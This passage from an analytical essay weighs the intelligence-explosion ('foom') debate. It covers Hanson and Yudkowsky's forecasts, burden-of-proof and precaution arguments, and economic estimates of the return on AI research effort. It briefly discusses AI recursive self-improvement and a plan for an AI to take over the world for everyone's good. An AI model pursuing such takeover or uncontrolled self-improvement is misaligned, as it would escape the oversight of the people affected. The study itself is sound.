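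The scoring also leaves out some of the boldest statements on both sides. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson (2008) called the idea of creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design "pure fantasy". Modern language models have come much nearer to this than he expected. But their raw data is mostly human writing, which supports his other claim, that AI would need a vast amount of content inherited from people.

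Yudkowsky did no better on this point. In a post from the same month, he made fun of people who planned to build AI without understanding intelligence. One such plan was to estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, raise enough money for a supercomputer of that power, and run the best available neural networks on it. AI companies later did something close to this.

The author could not settle two other disputes. The first was whether human knowledge is easy to replace. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that it is. But developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, which suggests the opposite. The second was how many deep insights AI still needed. Yudkowsky estimated about ten. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would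 multiply its power by about a million, and said that even this would be far from enough. People still disagree about whether recent progress came from a few simple ideas or hundreds of small improvements, partly because neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had said how to count an insight.

The record slightly favours Hanson's method. His correct predictions about sharing followed from a familiar pattern in the history of technology, in which early designs vary widely and later ones converge on common standards. His mistake about Cyc had no comparable support. Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power came from the kind of reasoning about brains and evolution that Hanson had called untested. This is a small reason to prefer abstractions that have already worked, but none of the five predictions was about the return on self-improvement. Sharing affects whether one project could pull ahead of the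 others, and the need for more computers affects how quickly an AI could improve, but neither shows whether each gain would lead to a larger one.

### Testing a threshold from below

Yudkowsky's theory is about what happens once AI passes a certain threshold of ability. Below that threshold, he expects people to do most of the work, and his forecasts look much like everyone else's. This may be reasonable, since you can be sure that an ice cube in a warm room will melt without knowing what shape it will be in five minutes. But that confidence comes from having seen a lot of ice melt, and nobody has seen an AI cross the threshold. If a theory makes no distinctive predictions below the threshold, ordinary progress there can neither support nor refute it.

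Some systems show measurable signs of a threshold before they cross it. While a nuclear reactor's multiplier k is below 1, a neutron from an outside source still starts a short chain, and the chain gets longer as k rises. On average, the chain contains 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting the first.

| Multiplier k | Total neutrons per starting neutron |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

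Physicists can therefore watch a reactor approach the threshold while it is still safe. In the toy model of self-improvement, the same formula, with q in place of k, gives the total that eventually follows from one improvement made by people. So a theory on which AI is approaching an explosion should predict that these follow-on gains are growing, while a rival theory with strong diminishing returns should predict that they will stay small or shrink.

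AI is a harder case than a reactor because q may change suddenly when a system gains a new ability, such as choosing its own research problems. Yudkowsky could reasonably say that a q of 0.5 today doesn't rule out a q of 1.1 next year. He would then need to name the ability that would cause the jump and predict q after AI acquires it. Otherwise he could explain any disappointing measurement by saying that AI hasn't reached the threshold yet.

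In a fair test, the sides would agree on how to measure follow-on gains, and each side would write down the range it expects by a certain date, with probabilities. It would also name the results it thinks should not happen and say beforehand how much each result would change its view, as Christiano did for the Olympiad. General questions about how impressive AI will become are a poor substitute, because AI can become very impressive even if people do all the improving.

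One question would not be enough to settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano gave the example of eight independent events, each of which he thinks is 4 per cent likely and Yudkowsky thinks is 12 per cent likely. If none of them happens, the odds shift by a factor of two in Christiano's favour. If exactly one happens, they shift by a factor of about 1.6 in Yudkowsky's favour. After either result, someone who began 90 per cent confident in the losing side would still be more than 80 per cent confident in it. Questions on which the two sides gave very different odds would settle the disagreement much faster, but Christiano and Yudkowsky spent many hours looking for some and found almost none.

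## How strong must the evidence be, and who has to supply it?

Hanson put the probability of foom below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. In November 2008 Hanson wrote that it was up to Yudkowsky "to show us" why the chance should be so high. Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson was placing a heavier burden of proof on Yudkowsky than on himself.

The gap between the two figures is smaller than it sounds. To move from 1 per cent to 10, you need evidence that is 11 times as likely if foom is coming as if it isn't. Equally strong evidence would move you from 10 per cent to 55. But Hanson's figure for Yudkowsky was only a lower bound, and Yudkowsky gave no probability when he included foom in a list of his positions that December.

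Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how large the claim was. Hanson took it to mean that an AI's capacity to do things would double about sixty times in roughly a week, or once every three hours. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it could build things atom by atom, and further gains after that. He also said his argument would hold equally well if the foom took two years.

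A gain of that size over two years would mean one doubling every five to sixteen weeks. Hanson expected the whole economy to grow faster than that after its next jump, so even by his standards the speed of the slower version of foom is not extraordinary. But he found it very unlikely that one AI would do all the growing.

### Explosions that people can imagine

Hanson's "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" describes an imaginary company that based its 0.1 per cent chance of explosive demand on models rather than on the record of real companies. If success would turn $1 million into $2 billion, that chance makes the expected return $2 million, and the investment looks good. But if only one such investment in 100,000 had ever paid that much, the expected return based on that record would be $20,000.

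Hanson thought Yudkowsky was making the same mistake by being impressed with how many ways AI growth could feed on itself. Ordinary economies are full of such loops. For example, a larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport lets industries specialise, which improves transport. Dozens of these loops usually add up to steady exponential growth, with rare jumps. Anyone can produce an explosion on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. Hanson wrote that a real foom would need a loop much stronger than whatever works against it.

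Yudkowsky pointed to the success of Microsoft and Google. He also argued that growing companies run into bad incentives, unwieldy organisation, regulation and taxes, and that few of these would hold back a single mind. Hanson answered that people take the easiest gains first, which slows progress no matter who is searching.

Hanson's count of past successes gives a starting probability, which evidence about the particular case can raise a lot. For example, an investor who had tried Google's search engine in 1998 had evidence beyond the failure rate of internet companies. In 2008 Yudkowsky had no working system to offer as similar evidence.

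Yudkowsky did try to shift the burden of proof, with what he called an "antiprediction". A man with a lottery ticket says his chances are fifty-fifty, because he will either win or lose. Telling him he won't win sounds like a bold forecast, but it only reflects how many other tickets there are. Yudkowsky thought that denying a gradual take-off was the same kind of claim. A processor running at 2 gigahertz performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. That is a narrow range on a scale where each mark is ten times the last, so he argued that an AI that fooms at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century.

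Yudkowsky called this a fairly naive version of the argument, and its result depends on the scale used. If a foom is equally likely to take any number of days up to a century, the chance that it takes less than a week is about 1 in 5,200. Everybody agrees that each ticket in a lottery is equally likely to win, but there is no such agreement about the possible speeds of a foom, so Yudkowsky had to argue for his scale like any other claim.

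### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on believers in the hypothesis. He grants that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level, but disputes the claim that self-improving machines would then rapidly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means improbable before considering the evidence, and he thinks the proposed growth rates qualify. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

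How improbable a claim seems at first depends on what you compare it with. Some readers have replied that world output accelerated in a similar way for much of history, so expecting the pattern to continue is hardly extraordinary. But that acceleration stopped around 1975, and it was in output rather than intelligence.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Machines that replaced those researchers would be left with the harder ideas. Many proponents of recursive self-improvement accept this and include it in their models, so the dispute is about how quickly research gets harder, which has to be measured.

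Third, bottlenecks can limit the gains from self-improvement. A chip project may have to wait for factories, and a computation can similarly be held up by a part that programmers can't speed up. If that part takes a tenth of the running time, the whole computation can become at most ten times faster. This rules out unlimited growth from speeding up the same computation, but a tenfold gain would still be very large, and a better algorithm might not need the slow part.

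The fourth is physics. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Limits like these must end any explosion eventually, but believers only need the limits to be far above the human level. Yudkowsky argued that they are, because a brain gives off about a million times as much heat per operation as the physical minimum. He also thought scientists wasted so much effort on red herrings and silly ideas that correcting these flaws would make their thinking at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Visible flaws show room for improvement, but not that anyone can make the improvements quickly.

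Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that the intelligence of computers grew as much.

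This reason depends heavily on the units. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of about 10 to 1, and 800 points means about 100 to 1. So if a programme's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invited believers to name a performance measure that grows exponentially, and these odds are one. But he is right that they also need to say what "a thousand times more intelligent" means, and why a machine with that score could design a better machine.

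Thorstad then examines the best-known arguments on the other side. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a small difference in ability let Turing design the computer while the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than Turing, but they didn't design computers.

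Bostrom gives a more detailed argument, in which the speed of progress equals the effort that goes into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the machine's intelligence, I, doubled at regular intervals in the past while effort stayed constant, difficulty must have fallen in proportion to 1/I. Once the AI supplies the effort, in proportion to I, the speed of progress becomes proportional to I divided by 1/I, or I², which produces an explosion. But if past effort had grown in proportion to I, difficulty would have stayed constant, and growth would be only exponential.

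Thorstad points out that research effort on chips rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 rather than staying constant. That alone doesn't defeat the argument, because the number of transistors grew more than a millionfold over the same period. If transistors measured intelligence, Bostrom's model would still predict an explosion. Thorstad's rebuttal therefore relies on his claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware, which depends on the units used to measure intelligence.

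Thorstad concludes that nobody should place substantial confidence in the hypothesis at present, although he gives no probability. That seems right for the strong version he attacks. His critics have a good reply about weaker versions. Even if no AI became vastly more intelligent than a person, AI researchers could vastly outnumber human ones, and that might change the world nearly as much. Thorstad himself says some weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration.

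### Allowing for a flawed argument

An argument can give a high probability for its conclusion and still deserve little trust. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule for taking this into account:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the event, and A means that the argument about it is sound. The argument can provide only P(X|A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Readers have to judge for themselves how likely the argument is to be sound, and how likely the event would be if it weren't.

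They devised the rule for reassuring arguments. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen. The probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Flaws are common enough for this to matter. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals.

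Doubt about a confident argument for foom has the opposite effect and lowers the probability of foom. Suppose that foom is 90 per cent likely if Yudkowsky's argument is sound and 2 per cent likely if it isn't, and that you give the argument a 30 per cent chance of being sound. The probability of foom is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.284, or about 28 per cent. The table varies your trust in the argument, and its last column assumes that foom is 0.5 per cent likely, rather than 2 per cent, if the argument is unsound. All the inputs are invented.

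| Chance that the argument is sound | Chance of foom, if 2 per cent likely otherwise | Chance of foom, if 0.5 per cent likely otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 46 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 28 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 11 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 2.9 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| 0 | 2 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

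You can reach 10 per cent while thinking that the argument is probably wrong, because it needs only about a one in eleven chance of being sound. Getting below 1 per cent is impossible in the first version, and in the second it requires giving the argument less than a 0.6 per cent chance of being sound. Noticing that a theory has not passed Hanson's vetting doesn't by itself justify that much certainty. So Hanson also had to show either that the argument almost certainly fails or that foom is extremely unlikely without it.

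Ord and colleagues say a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model derived from it, and correct calculations. You might give Yudkowsky's theory of optimisation a 60 per cent chance of being adequate and, if it is, give his growth equation a 50 per cent chance. The calculations take a few lines and are almost certainly correct, so the whole argument has about a 30 per cent chance of being sound. Testing whether AI research follows the equation could change this estimate far more than rechecking his mathematics would.

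More arguments help only if they can fail separately. Yudkowsky thought he had three that could each be enough, based on computers doing their own research, on the small difference between chimpanzee and human brains, and on how easily an AI could acquire more hardware. If each had a 10 per cent chance of being sound and they were independent, the chance that at least one was sound would be 27 per cent. But all three assume that extra thinking keeps bringing gains above the human level. They could all fail together if that is wrong, so the chance that at least one is sound might be little better than 10 per cent.

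Physicists have objected to the rule itself. *Probing the Improbable* uses it to examine fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far greater than that, so such a figure can't be the final answer. But Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports Mangano's objection that he could apply the one-in-a-thousand estimate "to everything". Ord answered that it should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence.

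That answer explains when the extra work is worth doing, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. The rule doesn't give the probability of a disaster if the safety argument fails, and a mistake in a physicist's paper does not make black holes dangerous. Critics of the collider had to justify their estimate of that probability, and so does anyone who uses the rule to predict foom.

### Confidence and precaution

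A probability too low to justify belief can still justify preparation. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) states the principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Doctors and judges can therefore be equally unsure of the facts and still be right to act differently. Hospitals treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is considered worse.

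Suppose that a foom would do 10,000 units of harm, and that a research programme costing 1 unit would prevent a tenth of it. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of foom is above 0.1 per cent, so someone who puts the chance at 0.5 per cent and someone who puts it at 10 per cent should both support it. Now suppose that strict limits on AI development would also prevent a tenth of the harm but cost 50 units. They are worth their cost only if the chance is above 5 per cent, so only the second person should support them.

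Hanson's own position fits this pattern. He thought foom very unlikely, but agreed that machine intelligence was a risk "well worth considering now" and that some people should work on making it friendly. He was much warier of a plan to build an AI that would take over the world for everyone's good. Unlike a research programme, such a plan requires confidence. Hanson wrote that most people who thought it could succeed would see it as an act of war, but that Yudkowsky should go ahead anyway if he were sure he was right.

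High stakes lower the probability at which it makes sense to act, but they don't make the event more likely. If the harm in the example doubled, the research programme would be worthwhile at a 0.05 per cent chance of foom instead of 0.1 per cent, but foom would be no more likely. Price discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after seals in its booster rockets failed in the cold. Engineers had warned against launching, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The danger to the seven astronauts was a reason to take the warning seriously, but the seals were likely to fail because of the cold.

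Price concludes that anyone who wants to set aside the risk of an AI catastrophe carries the heavier burden of proof. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. By that standard, a risk of "less than 1 per cent" is acceptable only if it is at least 100,000 times lower than 1 per cent.

One objection is that this principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger without a weapon gets a wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Price replies that we have to rely on experts to judge which warnings are credible, and that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is reasonable, but it means the warning needs some evidence before the stakes can count. Hanson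 had raised the same issue about UberTool, his imaginary company. Its possible gains were so large that even a tiny chance of success might attract an investor, but he asked what would convince anyone that it had even that chance.

Precaution also requires evidence that the preparations would work. Thorstad notes that safety methods designed for the rule-based AI of the past might be useless for today's systems, and that later generations may be richer and better informed. If the research programme prevented a thousandth of the harm instead of a tenth, it would be worth its cost only if the chance of foom exceeded 10 per cent. But waiting is also risky, because a foom without warning would leave no time to prepare.

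Hanson suggested making developers carry part of the burden by requiring them to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for any plausible harm their AI did. Their insurers would then have a reason to test the AI and slow its development if necessary. This could work well for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could pay for the harm that a foom might do, so someone else would still have to judge how likely a foom was.

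## Can the return on research effort be measured from past progress?

The chance of a foom depends partly on how quickly AI research gets harder. Economists have tried to measure this by comparing how fast a technology improved in the past, when people did nearly all the research, with how fast research effort grew. In AI, the usual measure of improvement is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation developers need to train a model to a given level of capability. If this year's methods reach last year's level with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled.

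### The Jones model

Most of these estimates use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponents are elasticities, so if research effort rises by 1 per cent, progress speeds up by λ per cent. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

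The other exponent, β, describes how past progress affects further progress. If β were 0, a fixed group of researchers could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, research has diminishing returns, and the same group's percentage gain shrinks each year. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, and 100 researchers are raising efficiency by 20 per cent a year. Once efficiency has quadrupled, those researchers will raise it by only 10 per cent a year, and maintaining the 20 per cent rate will take 200 researchers.

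Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but on a steady path two growth rates reveal the ratio between them.

1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β).
2. This growth rate itself rises or falls at the proportional rate λ × g_R − β × g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort.
3. On a steady path g_A stays constant, so λ × g_R = β × g_A.
4. Therefore g_A / g_R = λ / β.

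This ratio is the return on research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. In the example, it is 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy model to explain why a return of 1 is the dividing line. In the model, an AI writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of computers. Each time efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AIs. The first doubling takes two papers, and later ones take more.

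| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months needed for each doubling | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Research gets harder in both rows. In the fizzle, the number of papers needed for a doubling triples each time while the number of AIs doubles, so progress slows. In the explosion, the number of papers needed rises by half each time, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

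A return below 1 can still allow rapid progress for a while. Forethought calculates that if efficiency was doubling every month when AI took over the research, a return of 0.7 would lead to about a thirtyfold improvement within the first year.

### Putting numbers into the formula

The growth rates in the formula compound continuously, so yearly multiples have to be converted into natural logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. If research effort grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, g_R is ln 2.5, or 0.92. The table combines this value with three published rates of efficiency growth. Two of them cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text.

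| Efficiency growth per year | What the rate covers | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.41 / 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 3 times | Pretraining of language models in general | 1.10 / 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.30 / 0.92 | 2.5 |

Dividing the yearly multiples themselves would give 0.6, 1.2 and 4, and the middle figure agrees only by accident.

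The three rates measure different things, so it would make little sense to average them or to treat the lowest and highest as the ends of a margin of error. Someone asking whether a company could keep improving its pretraining methods needs a different row from someone asking about everything the company does to improve its models. Sources also disagree about the rate for all stages of development. Another estimate is 3.5 times a year, which gives a return of 1.4 instead of 2.5.

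Uncertainty about effort matters as well. If efficiency triples every year, the return is 1.6 if effort doubles and exactly 1 if effort triples.

The return is also only one factor in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues multiply it by two others, and acceleration requires a product above 1:

(return on research effort) × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency)

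In the toy model, the last two factors multiply to 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. If AI does only part of the research, their product may be lower. If it were 0.5, the return would have to exceed 2. They calculate that with a return of 1, a one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by 15 per cent.

### Chips, crops and chess programs

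Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues (2020) looked for diminishing returns in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They estimated how many researchers each industry could hire with its research spending, then divided the industry's growth rate by that number. This ratio fell in nearly every case, including semiconductors, where they found the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad mentions.

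Ideas can get harder to find while the return on research effort stays high, so the finding that they are getting harder to find is not by itself evidence against an intelligence explosion, though people often cite it that way. For chips, transistor counts grew a millionfold while research effort grew 18-fold. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these numbers, 13.8 to 2.9, or nearly 5. In the American economy, research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year since the 1930s and productivity by roughly 1.5 per cent, which gives a return of only about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases. Despite the high return, progress in chips did not become explosive, because better chips did not produce more chip engineers.

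Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) compared several statistical methods of estimating the return on software research effort. Chess programs are unusually well suited to such estimates because their ratings record progress over time, whereas in most areas of AI researchers have only an average growth rate. The estimated return for chess was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

The table compares this with estimates for other kinds of software. The figures for chess, language models and computer vision come from a list in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The research group Epoch AI produced the rest, which Forethought reports. The ranges are not all of the same statistical kind.

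| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimising under constraints | 1.1 | none given |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Image recognition, an earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 | none given |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | none given |

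Most of the central estimates are above 1, but three of the four ranges include 1. Forethought also makes a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median improvement was 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which suggests a return of around 4. But few of those programmers were trying to invent better algorithms, and the number who were may have grown at a quite different rate.

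From this evidence, Forethought's best guess for AI software is about 1 to 4. It raises the measured values for two reasons. Other improvements, such as better prompting and faster running, multiply the gains from better training, which might double the return. AI also gains new abilities that measures of efficiency miss, which might double it again. Forethought then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because computing power grew during past research but wouldn't grow in a purely software-driven explosion. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are as large as the differences between the fields in the table. The final range has 1 near its middle on a logarithmic scale, so it doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

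### What the records leave out

The figure of 1.89 for language models comes from measuring research effort by the number of published papers on language processing. That count misses work borrowed from other fields. For example, modern language models rely on residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network, and much of the research behind them was on image recognition. Adding every paper on image recognition would overstate the effort, since most of them have nothing to do with language.

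Researchers can measure effort inside a company such as OpenAI, but this leaves out the academics whose ideas the company uses. Academia's staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would show slower growth in effort and raise the estimated return.

A company's research effort includes computers as well as people. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3 times a year, and its spending on computing power about 3.7 times. With efficiency tripling each year, growth in staff alone implies a return of 1.3. But computing takes about two-thirds of research spending, and if it also counts for two-thirds of research effort, the return falls to 0.96. For the same company and the same rate of progress, the estimated return is therefore above or below 1 depending on whether effort includes computing.

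The measures of progress have problems too. Analysts often assume that efficiency has improved at a constant rate, because they have only one average for the whole period. Progress may have sped up since 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better algorithms may come from better training data. Developers seem able to gain from filtering out bad data only once, though AI might later help to produce good data.

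The formula gives the true return only when effort and efficiency grow at constant rates. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, so the true return is 1, and that effort and efficiency are each growing at a rate of 0.5 a year. If the growth rate of effort then jumps to 1, efficiency growth takes time to catch up. The measured return is 0.5 at first, 0.73 after a year and 0.88 after two. This matters for AI because staff numbers at the leading companies began growing rapidly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Many analysts divide efficiency growth from 2012 to 2023 by staff growth since 2022, which avoids this error but introduces another, because the two figures cover different periods.

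Better data would not fix every problem, because the model was designed for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research effort might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The model's equation puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

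It also treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky and Hanson had the same dispute about researchers who think faster, and records of human research still can't settle it.

### Gains that depend on scale

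Efficiency estimates usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small model as in a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the savings to the largest models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that work better at larger scales, chiefly the switch to the transformer design that language models now use, contributed a factor of about 2,700. The remaining factor of only 2.6 came from changes that would help equally at any scale.

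A 2.6-fold gain over eleven years is a growth rate of about 0.09 a year. With effort growing 2.5 times a year, the return on this part of progress is about 0.1. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the largest models, a gain of 2.5 times a year, gives a return of 1. The estimated return on the same research is therefore either close to zero or just high enough for progress to sustain itself, depending on whether computing power keeps growing.

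Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. An AI that improved only its algorithms would soon stop becoming more capable.

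They also give a reason to think the real situation may be less restrictive. Companies expected to use more computing power every year, so their incentive was to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. An AI with a fixed stock of computers would instead have reason to look for algorithms that work well on the computers it has, as many university laboratories do today. Past records cover only research done while computing power was growing, so they can't show how much researchers could have found by looking for other kinds of algorithms.

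### Can researchers replace computing power?

Even if good algorithms for a fixed stock of computers exist, finding them may take experiments that need more computers. Suppose that doubling both researchers and computing power doubles effective research effort, and that computing power accounts for two-thirds of the effect. Doubling only the researchers then raises effort by 2^(1/3), or about 26 per cent. If AI can supply more researchers but not more computers, the return is only a third as large. A return of 1.2 becomes 0.4, and even 2.5 becomes 0.83, so every case in the worked example now falls below 1 and progress slows over time.

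That calculation assumes that researchers and computers are moderately substitutable for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of computers, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually caps research effort no matter how many researchers there are.

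Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated how easily computing power can substitute for researchers, based on how much of each OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies then used far more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would mean that computing power is not a serious bottleneck.

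They then repeated the analysis assuming that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

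So the answer depends almost entirely on whether small experiments are good enough, and we can't tell that from the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power each company used for research. They assumed that the ratio of research to training computing power was always the same, and took that ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second analysis, this comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so unsurprisingly the number didn't change with prices.

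Forethought argues that researchers could run more experiments even with a fixed stock of computers. If better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, researchers can run twice as many experiments of that quality on the same machines. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. This reply is strong if researchers can keep their experiments the same size, but much weaker if each new generation of models needs larger experiments, because the saved computation then goes into running those.

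### An explosion in 49 per cent of simulations

Tadepalli has tried to combine much of this evidence in one calculation. In his model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, or in efficiency, which is how much work it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. Each has its own return, and an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. The tasks that AI can't do limit progress if only efficiency improves, and the same computers have to cover more tasks if only capability improves.

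He estimates the return on efficiency by dividing a growth rate of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86, which gives 1.07. Unlike most earlier estimates, this one relies mainly on the cost of running a model rather than training it. Running cost is the better measure here because it determines how many AI researchers a company can afford.

The return on capability is harder to estimate, since nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from the length of task that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate in tests by the evaluation group METR. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. He uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, well above 1. But the estimate of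 the spread rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If he fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the return falls to about 1.4.

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. In 49 per cent of the draws, both returns exceeded 1. The return on efficiency did so in 56 per cent and the return on capability in 85 per cent. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving mattered more than everything else combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did.

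Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, and his growth rate for efficiency shows why. That rate, 0.92, is a weighted average of four estimates. Three are between 0.92 and 1.17 and, each used alone, would give returns of about 1.1 to 1.4. The fourth is the 0.09 that Gundlach and colleagues found for gains that don't depend on scale, which would give a return of about 0.1. Averaging the four hides a disagreement about what would happen if computing power stopped growing.

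The simulations almost never draw a rate as low as 0.09, one of the four estimates behind the average, because 95 per cent of the rates they draw lie between 0.42 and 2.02. If that low estimate is the right one for a fixed stock of computers, an explosion is extremely unlikely. If it is irrelevant, leaving it out raises the average return to about 1.26, and explosions would occur in more than 49 per cent of simulations. The 49 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate under either view.

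The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, as Tadepalli acknowledges. Adding this bottleneck would make explosions less common. The model represents the possibility that AI becomes much better than any human at choosing what to research only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Accounting for it more fully could make explosions more common.

### Do rising research costs refute self-improvement?

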